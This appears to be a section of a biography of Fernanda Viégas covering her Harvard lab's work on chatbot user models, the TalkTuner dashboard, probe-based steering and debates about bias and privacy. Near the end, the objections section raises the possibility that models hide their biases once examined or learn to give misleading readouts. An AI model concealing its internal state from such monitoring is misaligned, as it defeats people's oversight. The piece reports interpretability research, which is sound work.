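In 2021 SIGCHI, the leading professional society for research on how people use computers, elected Viégas and seven others to its Academy. MIT Media Lab's *Rosalind Picard and Fernanda Viégas honored in 2021 CHI Awards* describes the Academy as an honorary group of people who have made substantial contributions to the field. SIGCHI's profile of Viégas begins with her work on AI and her interest in building society's expectations and values into the design and evaluation of AI systems, then covers her work on Wikipedia and the wind map. She was still co-leading PAIR, but she and Wattenberg were about to step back from its daily management to become professors at Harvard.

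## Harvard, and what chatbots infer about their users, since 2022

Viégas moved to Harvard in the spring of 2022, one term after Wattenberg. She is Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science at the engineering school, SEAS, and Sally Starling Seaver Professor at the Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study. When SEAS announced the appointments, it also mentioned that both had an affiliation with Harvard Business School, which her later biographies leave out. She said she was drawn by the chance to collaborate with people in health care, government, biology and law, and by "possibilities that don't exist in industry". She was also looking forward to making art again.

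She also kept a position at Google. The Berkman Klein Center's *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?* (2025), the page for a talk the two gave at Harvard that March, lists both as principal scientists at Google, and her undated Kempner Institute profile gives her the same title. Neither page shows whether she still held the post in late 2026.

She and Wattenberg lead the Insight and Interaction Lab at Harvard. Much of its work is on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. The lab studies what these models represent internally and how to show some of it to their users.

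### The suit and the dress

In 2023 Viégas tested ChatGPT's Portuguese by asking what she should wear to a formal work dinner. Portuguese speakers often have to choose a gender for the person they address. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she mentioned a dress, it switched to feminine forms without acknowledging the change. She told Wattenberg, and they wondered, "does it have an internal model of gender?" (Weaver 2025, *Inside the Black Box*).

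The switch alone doesn't answer that, because a program that only tracked which words tend to occur together would also move from "dress" to feminine endings, as Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) concede in *The System Model and the User Model*. But they suspected that ChatGPT had a user model, an internal representation of the person it was talking to, that included gender. They argue that chatbots should display such information during a conversation, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers.

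They start from the premise that neural networks form readable representations of whatever their training data describe. For example, a team that included both of them had trained a network only on transcripts of Othello games and found that it represented the state of the board. If chatbots do something similar, two representations seem likely to matter in almost any conversation. One is the user model, the chatbot's representation of the person it is talking to. A 53-year-old Londoner asking for advice on clothes would want to know if the chatbot had taken them for a teenager in Cleveland. The other is what they call the system model, the chatbot's representation of itself, which might reveal whether it is producing fact or fiction.

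Viégas and Wattenberg argue that a dashboard could tell users more than asking the chatbot would, because there may be things about its internal state that it "cannot or will not express". They also compare a dashboard to facial expressions, which people read during a conversation even though language can in principle convey everything.

The essay is openly speculative. Viégas and Wattenberg had run no user studies and had no specific evidence that any large system contained either model. They found it plausible that language models are, as some critics hold, just a haphazard collection of statistics. But a dashboard needs only a few readable features that affect the answers, even if the rest of the network is inscrutable. Its readings can also be imperfect. The screen in a Tesla sometimes shows nearby cars jumping between lanes at a stop light, which is a useful reminder to the driver that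 the system can be wrong.

### Reading a chatbot's picture of its user

A year later the lab had a working prototype, TalkTuner. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it with Viégas and Wattenberg as advisers, and describe the work in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They used Meta's openly available chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B so they could read its activations, and looked for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

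The team needed conversations labelled with facts about the user but couldn't find a suitable collection, so they used two language models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself, to generate 13,900 conversations in which the imaginary user was, for instance, a man or an older adult. They then used GPT-4 to classify the user's attributes from the text. Its answers matched the labels for 88 percent of the age conversations, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status, but were unreliable for education. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

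To read the user model, they added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word. They then trained linear probes on these activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, much as TCAV's classifier separated striped pictures from random ones. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

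*p* = σ(*x* · *θ*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the list of activations and *θ* the list of weights. Each layer of LLaMa2Chat has 5,120 activations, but suppose there were only two, with values (2, 1), and the probe for "upper class" had weights (0.6, 0.8). The sum is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe's output would be an 88 percent probability that the user is upper class.

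Researchers can also use a probe to steer the model by changing its activations while it writes its answer. If the program subtracts four times the weights from the invented activations, they become (−0.4, −2.2). The sum falls to −2 and the probability to 12 percent. If the chatbot relies on this direction, its answer should now suit a user with less money. Chen and colleagues did this in ten layers at once. Steering worked better with a second set of "control" probes, trained on activations from the end of the user's last message.

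They tested steering with 30 questions for each attribute, chosen because the answer might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question they steered the model in two opposite directions, then used GPT-4 to match the two answers to the two kinds of user, which guessing would get right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
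| Best accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Steering success with reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success with control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

In one case the model was asked how to get from Boston to Hawaii. It first offered direct and connecting flights, but after the team set the user's status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

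The probes might still have been responding to the user's words rather than to anything about the user. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, describe a test of this. They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", then did the same with other makes, from Kia upwards. A probe that had only learned to associate the word "Rolls-Royce" with wealth would react to both sentences in the same way. Viégas and Wattenberg concluded that the probe distinguished the user's wealth from a stranger's. The test covers only one attribute and one kind of sentence, but it addresses the doubt left by the dress example.

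The lab had earlier tried a similar kind of steering to make a model's answers more truthful. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, co-written with Viégas, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, small components that bring in information from other words in the text, to tell true answers from false ones. They then pushed a few dozen of the most informative heads in the "truthful" direction. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, this raised the share of true answers from a model called Alpaca from 32.7 to 66.6 percent. Pushing harder makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but uninformative. On a score that rewards both truth and information, putting sample answers in the prompt worked better than steering for another model, LLaMA-7B (49.5 against 43.5), and combining the two reached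 51.4. Gains on other tests of knowledge were smaller, between 1.5 and 5 percentage points. Li and colleagues say the method is far from enough on its own to ensure truthful answers.

### Nineteen people and a dashboard

TalkTuner adds a panel beside an ordinary chat window. The panel lists the four attributes, each with the chatbot's current best guess and a confidence percentage. The guesses start as "unknown" and change as the conversation goes on. A user who disagrees can "pin" an attribute to another value, and the chatbot rewrites its answer.

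Chen and colleagues recruited 19 people, 11 women and 8 men. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. Each asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, one with the readout for another, and one with the readout and controls for the third.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average, well below the figures for invented users. All the participants had degrees, and all but two were between 18 and 34. If the two older ones were under 65, guessing "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have averaged about 86 percent. The study is therefore weak evidence that the probes can tell real people apart. Over all turns, the probes were also less accurate for women (58.6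 percent) than for men (70.4 percent).

The study is more useful as a record of how people reacted. Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (average rating 6.11 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.00). Five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. One participant still preferred a visible user model, saying "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

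Nearly half the participants considered some answers biased. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three reported longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A woman who got better answers that way said it made her sad that the right settings didn't match her profile. Another asked the chatbot, "why didn't you recommend hiking when I said I was a girl?"

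The researchers hadn't anticipated some of these biases, which is a good reason to let ordinary users explore a system. But pinning an attribute makes the chatbot's guess artificially certain, and may push its activations further than normal conversation would. The examples show that the model can treat people differently, but not how often it does so when users leave the controls alone.

Trust in the chatbot rose for some participants and fell for others. Ten linked their trust to how accurate its inferences about them were, while people who discovered stereotyped answers often trusted it less. In their 2024 talk, Viégas and Wattenberg described users as becoming "wiser and more distrustful". Some loss of trust may be a success for a tool meant to help people judge a chatbot.

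### Stereotypes and other objections

In 2025 Viégas and Wattenberg took the prototype to a workshop at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard centre that studies the internet and society. Weaver reports four worries that researchers and technologists raised there:

- Some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight.
- A simple interface can obscure a complex system.
- Models might start to hide their biases once they "knew" that people were examining them.
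- Malicious users could turn dashboards into weapons.

The worry about stereotypes seems to me the most serious. The team trained TalkTuner's probes to recognise "female" users from conversations in which a language model played a woman, and another language model judged whether the steered answers looked female. High scores could mean that the models share the same stereotypes. Chen and colleagues partly answer this with the case of a male participant whom the dashboard wrongly identified as a woman while the chatbot was recommending dresses to him. The reading still showed how the chatbot was treating him, which a user needs to know. This defence works only if the reading matches the chatbot's behaviour. The team observed such matches several times but did not measure them across the study. The workshop's proposal was to use real conversations as well as synthetic ones.

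Viégas and Wattenberg had replied to some of the other worries in print. On simplicity, they argue in *Dashboards for AI* (2025) that a few important readings can be useful without a full account of the system. They accept that a malicious user might exploit the display to push a chatbot into a harmful state, but they compare the display to a speedometer, which makes driving safer overall even though it tempts some drivers to see how fast they can go.

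They are less convincing about a model that learns to produce misleading readouts. They think a readout would give people an advantage over a hostile system, because the system may not have access to the same information. In case the system tries to trick users into revealing the readings, they suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. That norm could help keep the readings from the system, but it doesn't address a model whose activations no longer mean what they meant when the researchers trained the probe. They say the problem needs more thought.

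### World models and later dashboards

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the lab later proposed criteria for world models that researchers can test by experiment. The definition is based on a homomorphism, a mapping that keeps the relations between things but may drop detail. For example, a metro map can preserve the order of the stations but not the distances between them. Similarly, a network has a world model under this definition if its activations preserve some of the structure of whatever produced its data, even if it can't simulate what would happen next.

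According to the paper, the hard part is keeping the definition from becoming trivial. Finding the word "dress" in the activations of a chatbot that has just read "dress" would not prove that the chatbot has a model of the user. The Rolls-Royce comparison was an attempt to rule out such a trivial explanation.

Other researchers have taken up the dashboard idea. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, cites it as a way to help users spot errors or to warn them when safety-relevant features become active. At the MIT Media Lab, where Viégas took her doctorate, Pat Pataranutaporn and two students have built an interface for people who design their own chatbots. As Pataranutaporn explains in MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), they compare a model's activations when it is told to show a trait, such as empathy or sycophancy, with those when it is told to show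 the opposite. They use the difference, a direction in the activations, to preview how a new chatbot is likely to behave. People in their study tended to overestimate their chatbots' good traits and underestimate the harmful ones.

This is closer to Viégas and Wattenberg's system model than to their user model, since it describes the chatbot rather than the person. It supports the general idea that information from inside a network can be useful to lay users. It doesn't test whether TalkTuner's results hold for other chatbots. Chen and colleagues studied only one, a small model that is now more than three years old.

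### Transparency, privacy and bias

Viégas has argued publicly for dashboards largely by using the history of railways. In a talk at Radcliffe on 8 November 2023, she described a family visit that summer to the National Railway Museum in York. Early steam locomotives had controls to go and stop but few instruments, and the result, in her words, was "a bunch of locomotive explosions and people dying". Engineers later built dynamometer cars, carriages full of equipment for measuring a locomotive's performance. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes her as saying that this "gave me a lot of hope".

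The Harvard Crimson reported that the visit had inspired the AI dashboard, but she and Wattenberg had already proposed one in an essay in May. The trains gave her a way to explain the idea, and the two used them again at a public colloquium in October 2024, where they described the dynamometer car in their slides as a "laboratory on wheels". The comparison is a good argument for measuring AI systems but a weaker one for showing everybody the measurements. Dynamometer cars were for engineers, and passengers didn't have to interpret the results. A probe for "upper class" also depends on the examples somebody chose, whereas steam pressure has an agreed physical meaning.

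The abstract for *AI Dashboard Design*, a talk Viégas gave in December 2024, nevertheless states that interpretability can make neural networks safer and more effective only if it is accessible to lay users as well as experts. This extends the aim of "democratizing" visualization that she pursued with Many Eyes. Requiring access for lay users is hard to justify from a study of 19 people, since experts can also find and fix faults that users never see.

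On bias, she told the Radcliffe audience that language models reflect the material they learn from. She showed a tool from PAIR in which an older language model, BERT, completed "Jim worked as a ___" with jobs such as policeman, and the same sentence about Jane with jobs such as nurse. She also described a chatbot whose answers favored smaller government when the user claimed to be conservative and bigger government when the user claimed to be liberal. Most people couldn't notice this from their own conversation. She wanted "a little warning sign, just like my car dashboard", for instance when a chatbot moved from fact to fiction, and said this was hard but doable.

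Wattenberg puts more emphasis on how tailoring can also be useful. He told Weaver that one system may give opposite answers to different people, which can be effective or problematic. He also said that people should treat AI as something with "a point of view". Viégas asked, "If it's using these demographics about me, what is happening to privacy?"

A dashboard lets people see and correct what a chatbot has inferred about them, but the same probes could give a company a label for each customer. Weaver quotes the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain on a car dealer's chatbot that works out how much a buyer is ready to spend. Zittrain wants operators to tell people what their models "believe" about them and let them correct mistakes. That would require an interface to show the readings and rules about who may use them.

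In their 2025 article, Viégas and Wattenberg noted that speedometers work together with speed limits, and argued that society can hardly agree on limits for AI systems while the relevant internal states remain invisible. They thought controls might be especially important for protecting children, but did not propose a limit for any particular reading.
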